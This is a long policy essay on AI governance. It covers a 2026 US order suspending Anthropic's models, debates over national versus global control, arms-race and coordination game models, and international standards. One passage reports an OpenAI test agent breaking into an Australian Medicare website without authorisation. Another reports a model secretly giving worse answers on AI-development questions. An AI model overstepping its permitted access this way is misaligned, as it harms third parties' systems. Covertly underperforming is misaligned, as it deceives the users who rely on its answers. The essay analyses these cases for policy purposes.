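The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, unless the Commerce Department granted a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone that night, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the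 letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It also argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, new releases would practically stop.

The government did have a security case. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A model that finds software flaws quickly helps attackers as well as defenders, so even a short delay could give defenders time to make repairs. CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and America, adds that controls on chips had disappointed American officials, since China found other ways to train capable models. Controlling the models themselves was a logical next step. But the ban shut out security teams in allied countries, who also needed time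 to repair their systems.

Businesses that had already adopted Fable had to find every program that used it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, warns that a replacement model may need fresh checks against company policy, contracts and industry rules. For example, a hospital that used Fable to summarise patients' records might have to test the summaries again. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the research firm Gartner told clients that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using. Gartner seems to have overlooked Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023, though that cut off only people in Italy.

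Allies reacted quickly. Discussing dependence on particular models, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said it is "never a good idea to have one option". A spokesman for the European Commission said the case underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. CEPA reports fears of an American "kill switch". The EU had a particular grievance, because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away within days.

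The government began to back down on 26 June, when it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. The company also promised officials early access to its most capable models.

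Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The government had ruled out mandatory licensing on 2 June, but four weeks later it announced that it had approved a model.

### Was it a misuse of power?

The dispute with the Pentagon makes it natural to suspect retaliation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls Anthropic a "political enemy" of the administration in *Leviathan Waking*, an essay he published four days after the order. He thinks officials had little time, little technical background and a prejudice against the company. But he also blames Anthropic for being obstinate and repeatedly says the facts are unclear. Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, one of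 Anthropic's main rivals, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, which complicates his own position.

Some facts count against retaliation. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, yet in late June it limited the release of its own new models, reportedly at the government's request. The controls also lasted about as long as the official had predicted on the first day. On the evidence so far, officials may well have acted mainly out of fear of cyberattacks. But without written reasons or a published test, an honest security decision is hard to tell from a political one, so companies have to prepare for both.

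Other critics focus on what the order did to American policy. Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic. In a Brookings commentary, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls that President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which alarmed everyone else. Foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and distrust lasted for years despite later reforms. Kerry expects the Anthropic order to have a similar effect. He counts about 46 countries putting public money into their own AI projects, though many started before June.

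Chatham House calls the new approach "ad hoc government control" and doubts that it improved security. Blocking a model just before its release doesn't stop the developer from building the next one, and shutting out foreign safety institutes means fewer people can study the risks.

Nobody has measured how much the order reduced AI adoption. The direct effect was probably small, because customers could still use Anthropic's older models or those of its competitors. The larger effect may come from buyers who hesitate to rely on American models, though their hesitation could fade if nothing similar happens again. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, said that the order might be "a one-off". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese models will attract some buyers as a back-up, but that no other country is close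 to matching American data centres and chips.

### The power itself, or the lack of rules

Opponents of central control can fairly say that one authority, in a single evening, stopped people around the world from using a leading product. The damage was limited because Anthropic had competitors that the order did not cover. An authority with the same power over every model could have left users with nothing to switch to.

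Most of the critics conclude instead that the government should have agreed on clear rules beforehand. Ball points out that when the FDA rejects a drug, it has to rely on grounds set out in law and explain its objections in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to the courts. He wants Congress to pass a law that binds both the AI industry and the government, though he doesn't want an FDA for AI. MacKenzie's *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the government needs the power to block advanced models in "extraordinary situations", under consistent rules that keep out favouritism. Even Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical facts.

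The case for clear rules seems stronger. The United States had no AI licensing agency, but that did not protect Anthropic or its customers, because officials could use export law instead. Governments have emergency powers whether or not they create an AI regulator. Clear rules can make each decision to block a product fairer, but a permanent agency might still make such decisions more often than officials who have to improvise.

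The June order was also national control, imposed by an administration that rejects global governance. Canadians and Europeans lost access to the models because of a decision in Washington over which they had no vote. For them, this was close to the control by a distant authority that Kratsios had warned about in New Delhi. The case is therefore weak evidence of how an international body would behave. If a global authority could forbid a model everywhere, misuse of that power could do even more damage, since nobody could turn to a developer in another country. An agreement between governments to limit sudden cut-offs would reduce the damage.

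*Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, also objects to acting alone, arguing that the danger comes from the general growth of AI's abilities and not from any one model. On this view, blocking Fable could not solve the problem, and a solution would need collective action, which the essay considers impossible for now.

### Companies have power too

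A common reply to warnings about state power is that if governments step back, a few companies will decide who gets AI and on what terms. Before the government intervened, Anthropic had decided which organisations could use Mythos to protect their systems. Foreign diplomats complained to Kerry that the first group was entirely American.

In another example, Anthropic initially programmed Fable to give deliberately worse answers to some questions about building advanced AI, without telling the user. A researcher could have unknowingly relied on a sabotaged answer. Ball thought this was plainly unfair, and Anthropic soon dropped the policy after widespread complaints.

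The problem would be worse if one company got far ahead. American Affairs, a policy journal, notes that leading AI companies have taken seriously the possibility that the first developer of superhuman AI could gain unlimited market power. It cites OpenAI's decision to cap its investors' profits at 100 times their investment. OpenAI dropped that cap when it restructured in 2025, which suggests the public should not depend on limits that companies set for themselves.

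But companies can also protect people from the state, as Anthropic did, whatever its motives, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance. A government that can shut down a company's main product can put strong pressure on the company to reverse such a refusal. So public authority over AI companies is safest when officials cannot use it to win unrelated disputes.

### Limits on the authority

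Published criteria are one such limit. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring weaknesses in a model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes scoring a weakness by how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it helps with, how little effort an attack would take, and how easily others could discover the method. Officials could then say in advance what score would justify a ban, and apply that threshold to every developer. But some of the largest companies in the industry are writing the scale, which is how Stigler would expect capture to begin. A public body should at least be able to change it, and smaller developers should have a say in it.

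Criteria can leave room for judgement. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows "guided discretion" from banking, where supervisors watch a published measure of how fast credit is growing. They may depart from the measure, but they have to address it publicly. If the commerce secretary had been under a similar rule in June, he could still have blocked Fable, but he would have had to explain why Fable's score justified the block.

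Time limits would force officials to reconsider emergency orders. If the law had made these orders expire after 14 days, officials would have had to renew the controls on Anthropic with written reasons by 26 June or let them lapse. But a limit can be too short. Drug reviewers made worse decisions close to a deadline, so an authority might need one extension for difficult cases.

Appeals are harder to arrange. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on such controls, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review. An ordinary lawsuit would have been too slow anyway, since the controls lasted only 18 days. A useful appeal would need judges or technical experts who could see secret evidence and rule within days. The models could stay off until the ruling if the danger was serious.

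Proportional duties deal with the fixed-cost problem by asking less of firms that can do less harm. Mehta proposes a score for how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

score = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* measures how independently it can act and *R* how widely people use it, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Suppose a start-up's model was trained with a tenth of the leading model's computing power, is half as autonomous and has 1% of its reach. The start-up's score would be 0.05% of the leader's, and its duties would be correspondingly light.

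Mehta designed the scheme for models that laboratories use internally, but the same principle could apply to products on sale. Since the score rises gradually, a growing firm would take on new duties gradually too, whereas French firms face theirs all at once when they hire a fiftieth worker. But Mehta would also put the most important laboratories in a special category with stricter duties, which would create a new threshold. Autonomy and reach are partly matters of judgement, so companies near that threshold would have good reason to lobby over how the regulator measures both.

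## Harm that crosses borders and competition that lowers safeguards

Published criteria and appeals can make a national authority fairer, but its orders still mostly apply only within its own country, and some of the harm from AI comes from abroad. Economists call this a spillover, or externality, meaning a cost that one party's choice imposes on others who had no say in it. Benefits can also spill over.

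### The breach of an Australian health portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing a model internally and had set an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the Australian government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after finding a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed the server's files, and created a small test file.

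The damage was slight. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the data were aggregated statistics and that the agent had seen nobody's medical records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He complained about the delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs the website until 10 September, 83 days after the breach happened. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Another week passed before the prime minister's office heard, so Australia's government caused some of the delay.

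No rule about AI adoption in Australia could have prevented the breach, because no Australian had bought or used the model. A licence requirement for products on sale would not have covered the model either. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that it was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The American government could have required safeguards during training, but an American official who considers only harms and benefits to Americans has little reason to protect a website in Canberra.

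Australia can still do some things alone. It can repair its websites, a taskforce is investigating whether OpenAI broke Australian law, and the government may introduce an AI safety law in 2027. But it needs help from abroad to learn about such breaches quickly. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised, called the breach part of "an emerging global challenge", and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such events. The day after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach, he told the UN General Assembly that countries could seize the opportunities of the moment, "but we can only do it together", according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026).

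### AI-assisted attacks

The Medicare breach was an accident, but people also use AI for deliberate attacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe growing evidence of this in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned after the first AI summit in 2023. AI companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Misuse is harder to trace when attackers use open models, which anyone can download and run, so the companies' analyses probably miss some of it.

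These attacks can cross several borders. A developer in one country publishes a model, a criminal in a second downloads it, and a hospital in a third loses its records. The developer bears almost none of the hospital's loss, so it has little reason to consider that loss when deciding what to publish.

Countries can still provide some of the defence themselves. If hospitals can stop many attacks by installing updates promptly, their government can pay for that without any other country's agreement. The better such defences work, the weaker the case for international controls on models, though poorer countries would find the defences harder to afford.

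### What coordination is for, and what it costs

Bengio and colleagues also set out the case for international coordination and its drawbacks. Their advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Their report lists four problems that are harder to solve without strong coordination: harm crosses borders, firms can move to avoid strict rules, some governments have much less capacity to govern AI than others, and incompatible national standards divide markets.

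It then lists the drawbacks. Coordination limits national sovereignty, and negotiations drag on when countries have different priorities and values. Governments also experiment less with regulation and have less freedom to fit rules to their own institutions and culture. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and they leave open where coordination is necessary and what form it should take.

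According to the report, the United States produced 64.5% of the models that the research organisation Epoch AI classed as notable in 2024, and China produced 24.2%. Most other countries therefore depend on AI that foreign companies build under foreign rules, which helps to explain why so many are interested. When hospitals and banks in many countries rely on the same model, a single flaw can cause failures in all of them at once.

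### Three countries and one rule

Under the decentralisation theorem, which the American economist Wallace Oates set out in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), letting each area choose its own level of a service is at least as good as imposing any single level on all of them, because people in different places want different things. The theorem applies to services that affect only the people of the area that provides them and that cost a central government as much as a local one. The first condition fails when there are spillovers, meaning that one area's choices affect people elsewhere. The choice between central and local control then depends on whether the differences in what areas want matter more than the harm they do to each other.

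The same trade-off applies to AI rules. Let three countries each choose a level of strictness *s*. Each has an ideal level *t*, which is 2 for the first country, 5 for the second and 8 for the third. The first might have few radiologists and be glad of an imperfect scan reader, while the third has plenty. Each country loses the square of the distance between its rules and its ideal, but benefits when the others are strict:

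welfare = −(*s* − *t*)² + *e* × (the other two countries' strictness added together)

The number *e* measures the spillover. It is close to zero for an AI that reads medical scans, since a tumour missed in one country harms nobody abroad, and much larger for rules on testing agents with internet access.

If each country decides alone, it chooses its own ideal, because it ignores the benefit to the others. Total welfare is then 30*e*. A central authority that has to set one level for all three would do best with 5 + *e*, the average ideal plus an allowance for the spillover. That changes total welfare by

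3*e*² − 18

The 18 is the loss from ignoring differences between countries, since the first and third are each 3 away from the average and 3² + 3² = 18. The uniform rule does better than independent choice only if *e* is greater than √6, about 2.45.

The countries could instead agree that each will tighten its own rules by *e*. Each then loses *e*² by moving away from its ideal but gains 2*e*² from the other two, so the total gain is 3*e*² however small the spillover is. With *e* = 1, the results compared with independent choice are:

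| Arrangement | Levels of strictness | First country | Second country | Third country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | 6, 6, 6 | −17 | +1 | +1 | −15 |
| Each tightens by 1 | 3, 6, 9 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Common floor of 3 | 3, 5, 8 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A modest spillover is therefore a good reason for governments to coordinate, but not to hand the decision to one authority that treats everyone alike. Even at *e* = 3, where the uniform rule gains 9, the agreement gains 27. So governments could also reasonably coordinate on agents while leaving scan readers to national regulators.

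Strict rules can also harm other countries. The American order of June 2026 cut off Canadians and Europeans from Anthropic's models, so *e* was negative for them. When *e* is negative, the best agreement is for each country to loosen its rules, and the gain is again 3*e*².

A central authority that knew every country's ideal could order levels of 3, 6 and 9 and do as well as the agreement. But it doesn't know those ideals, which is the problem Hayek described. The agreement has a related problem, because each government knows its own ideal but has a reason to lie about it. If the first country claims that its ideal is 1, tightening by 1 takes it only to 2, which is its true ideal. If all three countries do this, they all stay where they were and the agreement gains them nothing.

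Negotiators need less information to set a common floor, since they only have to know roughly what the laxest country wants. The floor still fails if they guess badly. With *e* = 1, a floor of 4 produces no gain and a floor of 5 produces a loss of 3. The first country loses even at the right floor, so it would refuse to sign unless the others offered something in return. If each of them gave it 0.6, it would gain 0.2 and they would still gain 0.4 each. In practice, they might offer access to chips or help with testing.

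The model assumes that each country's strictness protects the others equally. Cyberattacks may work differently, because a criminal can get tools from the least protected source. If so, raising the laxest country's rules would do more good than the model implies, which would strengthen the case for the floor.

### The race in safeguards

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem among companies. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments can face the same choice if they see AI as strategically important and think other countries are doing less.

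Here is a simple version with two developers, A and B. Each is about to release a model and can either test it fully or skip the tests and release it three months earlier. They compete for £10 billion in profit, which they share equally if they release at the same time. If only one skips the tests, it takes £8 billion. Each untested model also costs both companies an expected £2 billion, because an accident with either model would frighten customers away from both. Their profits, in billions of pounds, are:

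| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| A skips the tests | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A earns more by skipping the tests, whether B tests (6 against 5) or skips (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both skip the tests and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. These figures count only the companies' own losses, not those of others such as the Australian government.

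Liability could end this race. If each developer expected to pay another £1.5 billion for harm from its own untested model, testing would be the better choice whatever its rival did. But if only A's country passes a liability law, B still skips the tests and earns 6 while A earns nothing, so A's government may well decide not to pass it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team has a skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which equals the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

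If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of

μ/(*nh*)

or 1 if that is lower. Here *n* is the number of teams and *h* is their enmity, which is 1 if a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster and close to 0 if it hardly minds who wins. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Four teams choose 0.25, and the chance rises to 75%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely.

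More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when two bitter rivals can see each other's skill, because the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. The lead averages a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This complicates the case for transparency, since an agreement that reveals each laboratory's progress could make the race worse. Reports on safeguards and accidents carry less of this risk, though they may also reveal something about a company's progress.

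The conclusions depend on there being a single, final winner, but developers release one model after another, and repeated contact makes cooperation easier. In the two-company table, A could promise to test for as long as B does, and to stop testing for good if B ever skips a test. Skipping would then bring B an extra £1 billion once and cost it £4 billion at every later release. B would keep testing as long as it valued the next release at least a fifth as much as the current one. The arrangement fails if B believes the current model will decide the contest for good, which is why forecasts about superhuman AI matter so much in this argument.

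Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves that this kind of trap arises in a single round if each party does better by skipping safeguards whatever the others do, and everyone is worse off when all skip them than when nobody does. Computer-checked proofs confirm the result, but they cannot establish whether AI developers meet these conditions. Dasdan argues that they may, and that the prospects for coordination are worse for AI than they were for past arms control on most of eight dimensions. That comparison rests on qualitative judgements, so it is much less certain than the theorem.

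The situation could also be what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the others to show it. If A would earn only 4 by skipping tests alone, perhaps because hospitals and banks refuse untested models, it would test whenever it trusted B to test. Reassuring each company that the other will test would then matter more than punishing companies that skip tests.

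It is hard to give reassurance when nobody knows where the danger begins. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When players did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI developers may be in a similar position, because they disagree about which abilities would make a model too dangerous.

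Mengesha proposes a public registry in which laboratories, cloud companies and governments would say in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. Some might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Rivals would learn how a company would respond to danger, but not necessarily how good its models are, so the registry may avoid part of the problem that Armstrong and colleagues found.

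There is some evidence that competition already affects safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allows a developer to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous level of ability without those safeguards. A company that expects to be undercut has good reason to include such a clause, but if every company has one, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

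Safeguards have not collapsed, though. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Several developers also added protections to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models were dangerous. Developers in a pure prisoner's dilemma would not be expected to do this. Concern for reputation, fear of regulation and worry about accidents may all have motivated them. It is too early to know whether these voluntary measures will last as competition increases.

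### Moving to the weakest rules

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the place with the weakest rules. Even the threat of it can change the law, because governments want to attract companies and keep the ones they have.

In the three-country example, suppose each country gains 2 points for every unit by which its rules are laxer than the average of the other two. Each then sets its rules one unit below its own ideal, at 1, 4 and 7. The gaps between them stay the same, so no country attracts more companies than before, and each loses a point because it considers its new rules too weak. This happens even if *e* is zero. Arbitrage could therefore justify an agreement on scan readers too, if governments were competing for the companies that make them.

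Opponents of regulation can reply that this competition is useful. If officials' fear of blame has made a country's rules stricter than its people need, competing for companies brings the rules down to the right level, and an agreement between regulators would prevent that correction. So the competition is harmful only where the original rules were about right or too weak.

Thierer calls the same behaviour "innovation arbitrage" but draws the opposite conclusion to Bengio and colleagues. He expects developers to move to hospitable countries, and to do so more easily than in the past because so much technology is no longer physical. He therefore doubts that strict controls can work at all.

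How easily a company can escape a rule by moving depends on what the rule covers. A developer with European users cannot escape the GDPR by moving its office to Singapore, and a rule about hospital software applies wherever the hospital is. Companies can more easily escape rules on training and internal testing, where no customer ties them to a place. OpenAI's test run, for example, could have reached the Medicare portal from almost any country. But the largest training runs need enormous data centres with reliable power, which a company cannot move in a few months. Thierer's point that physical things matter less therefore fits a small software firm better than a frontier laboratory.

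### Would a major power bind itself?

Even if an agreement would benefit everyone, governments may refuse to sign it, or sign and then cheat. Thierer predicted in 2023 that "no major global power is going to preemptively tie its hands" while its adversaries advance. Rivals might develop AI in secret, and a country that held back could face attacks by machines too fast for people to stop. He adds that states have broken arms treaties before, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly built biological weapons after signing a ban. Inspectors have even lost track of uranium, and he expects software to be harder to control.

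The American position in New Delhi is consistent with Thierer's prediction. But he was arguing against bans, pauses and a global regulator. In the same study, he calls "continuous communication, coordination, and cooperation" essential and gives a large role to informal rules. His objection is therefore strong against a treaty that caps how powerful models may be, but it hardly applies to an agreement to report breaches within a few days. A government that promises to pass on such reports gives up little or no military advantage.

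Supporters of stronger agreements reply that inspectors can check whether countries are complying. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of recent proposals, recommends strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how it manages risk. Computing power is a convenient measure because chips are easier to find and count than lines of code.

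Imperfect checks can still deter cheating. The two players in the payoff table could be governments that stop cooperating for good once either is caught cheating. If they value the next round at 90% of the current one, a 3% chance of detection in each round is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If they value it at 50%, the chance has to be 25%. This calculation assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent country. Real inspectors sometimes would, and a false accusation could end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

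The technical problems are serious too. Developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, rather than when they train it. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make limits on training less effective. They also discuss hardware that can confirm which programs are running on a chip, but it cannot detect every threat, and some versions need special equipment. Even *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of a treaty, acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Its options for dealing with violators include sanctions and destroying their infrastructure. A government that fears being wrongly accused would hesitate to agree to such penalties.

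Another reply is that an agreement does not need every country. In the example with *e* = 1, if only two of the three countries cooperate, their best agreement is to tighten by half a unit each, which leaves each of them 0.25 better off. The third country gains 1 without tightening at all. Together the three gain 1.5, half as much as they would if all of them took part.

The weakness of this plan is that the outsider gains one point whether or not it joins, so it has no reason to sign. Scott Barrett similarly found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that when cooperation would bring large gains, agreements that rely only on each member's own interest tend to attract few members. A coalition can give outsiders a reason to join by reserving some benefits for members, such as early warnings of software flaws or easier access to advanced chips.

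Thierer is uneasy about small coalitions for a different reason. He thinks countries that can't agree on common rules might act against a threat on their own. His example is Stuxnet, a computer virus probably created by the United States and Israel, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme and also infected systems outside Iran. A coalition that enforced AI limits this way could cause the cross-border harm it wanted to prevent, though one that only shared test results and incident reports would be much less dangerous.

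It also matters which countries join. An agreement between the United States and China would have covered almost nine-tenths of the notable models of 2024, so few countries need to sign. But if Thierer's argument is right, these two are the least likely to do so. A coalition without one of them could still agree on what its hospitals and ministries buy and how quickly its companies report accidents. It could not stop a developer outside the group from publishing an open model that attackers anywhere could download.

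## How common standards and public trust can speed adoption

An agreement to limit cross-border harm usually makes at least one country's rules stricter. Governments can also coordinate on tests and paperwork, which makes AI cheaper to sell and may bring products to small countries that vendors would otherwise skip.

### One scan reader in ten countries

Suppose a company wants to sell its scan-reading software in ten countries. It has to spend £200,000 on tests and £100,000 on lawyers, translation and forms in each one, so the total is £3 million. If the regulators accept one set of test results but keep their own forms, the total falls to £1.2 million. Under mutual recognition, the company gets full approval in one country and pays perhaps £10,000 to register in each of the others.

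| Arrangement | Cost of ten countries | Cost of one more country |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests and paperwork | £3,000,000 | £300,000 |
| One shared test, separate paperwork | £1,200,000 | £100,000 |
| Mutual recognition | £390,000 | £10,000 |

The last column matters most for adoption. If a small country's hospitals would bring the company £50,000 in profit before approval costs, it will sell there only under mutual recognition. The gap grows with every software update that needs new tests. If one country requires vendors to keep patients' images for audits and another requires them to delete the images, the company has to maintain two versions.

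Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that differences between countries' AI rules favour large firms, which can afford a separate system for each legal environment. They want compatible rules rather than identical laws. Their model is the shipping container, which crosses borders even though countries have different speed limits and drive on different sides of the road. Trade would stop only if a country insisted on a container that didn't fit other countries' ships and lorries. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Google would itself save money if countries' rules matched.

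Nobody seems to have measured what differing rules cost AI vendors, so the estimates come from other kinds of trade. *The Cost of Compliance with Product Standards for Firms in Developing Countries* (2005), by Keith Maskus, Tsunehiro Otsuki and John Wilson, used a World Bank survey of exporters and found that meeting foreign requirements cost the average firm about $425,000 up front, or 4.7% of the value it added. Some of that spending buys safety, so common rules would save only the duplicated part. In *Do Standards Matter for Export Success?* (2006), Maggie Chen, Otsuki and Wilson found that foreign testing procedures reduced the share of output that firms exported by 9%. Faveri and colleagues cite a much larger estimate, that good digital trade rules raise digital trade by 11% to 44% in successive years, but the range is wide and those rules cover far more than product tests.

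Regulators of medical devices already share some of this work. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer's procedures can serve the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow a device.

Full mutual recognition takes longer. In 1998 the EU and the United States signed an agreement that covered drug factories and medical devices, among other products. They began to rely on each other's factory inspections only in 2017, under a revised text, and the FDA did not accept the inspectors of every EU country until 2019. The part on medical devices was never fully put into practice.

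The inspectors had some reason to be slow. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid it when auditors visited. TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, had certified the company's quality system, and under European rules that certificate let the company sell the implants throughout the EU. By the time French authorities withdrew the implants in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had them. If a vendor can choose who approves its product, every country in the scheme depends on the least careful approver.

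### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to refuse

ISO and IEC, two federations of national standards bodies, run a joint committee on AI. A member proposes a standard, experts (many of them company employees) write drafts, and the national bodies comment and vote. The text passes if two thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The process often takes about three years.

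The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. The organisation has to set a policy, name the people responsible, assess risks, and consider how each system could affect individuals and society. It also has to train staff, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and suppliers, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. Faveri and colleagues think the standard is about as widely accepted as any could be this early.

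But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy. A vendor could in principle hold a certificate and sell a mediocre scan reader, as long as it had assessed and documented the weaknesses. The French implant maker also had a certified quality system, so a hospital would still need a test of the software itself.

Legislators can give legal force to a standard by naming it in a law. Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, as passed, let companies defend themselves by showing that they followed ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. The EU AI Act goes further. If a company follows the official European standards, authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the Act that those standards cover. A company may prove compliance another way, but few will want the extra expense and risk.

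Those European standards also cause duplication. The EU's standards bodies began writing their own quality-management standard for AI, partly because the international one focuses more on an organisation's goals than on people's safety and rights, so a vendor may need to meet both. Faveri and colleagues report that politics has weakened cooperation between the European and international bodies. They also describe China's domestic AI standards as mandatory.

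Purchase contracts can have the same effect, especially if a health ministry requires a certificate in every tender. Trade law adds some pressure, since members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist.

### What GSM did for mobile phones

In the early 1980s, European countries had incompatible mobile networks, so a phone that worked in Germany was useless in Britain. European telephone authorities began work on a common digital system, GSM, in 1982. Operators from 13 countries agreed in 1987 to build it, and the first commercial network opened in Finland in 1991. Manufacturers could then sell one handset across the continent, and travellers could use it abroad. GSM later became the main system in most of the world.

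The process was only partly voluntary, because European law reserved radio frequencies for GSM. The United States let each operator choose its technology and got several incompatible networks. Harald Gruber and Frank Verboven compared about 140 countries in *The Evolution of Markets under Entry and Standards Regulation* (2001). They found that the older analogue phones spread faster in countries with a single standard, though competition between operators also helped. The data end in the 1990s, so they provide little evidence about GSM.

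Faveri and colleagues argue that the split between GSM and its main American rival, CDMA, shut out small handset makers that could not afford to support both. But CDMA made better use of radio frequencies, and the designers of Europe's next generation of phones adopted its basic technique. If the whole world had settled on GSM in 1990, CDMA might never have been tested in the market. Hayek's case for many separate experiments is therefore strongest early on, before anyone knows which design is best.

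A common standard doesn't guarantee an open market. Rudi Bekkers, Geert Duysters and Bart Verspagen found in *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure* (2002) that five companies supplied about 85% of the GSM market in 1996, helped by their patents and alliances.

Economists also worry that a standard can lock people into a poor design. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard layout, which typists kept because they had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better layout was weak.

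A clearer failure involved a standard that NIST published in 2006. It included a method that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted for generating the random numbers used in encryption. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had designed the method could have kept a secret key for predicting the numbers. NIST didn't tell people to stop using it until 2013, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. By then companies had built the method into products used in many countries. Outsiders could find the flaw because NIST had published the standard, but they had no power to make NIST fix it.

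### Standards for AI agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, three days before Kratsios spoke in New Delhi. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says that agents are useful only if they can work with outside systems and data. It warns that developers may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" without reliable agents and compatible systems.

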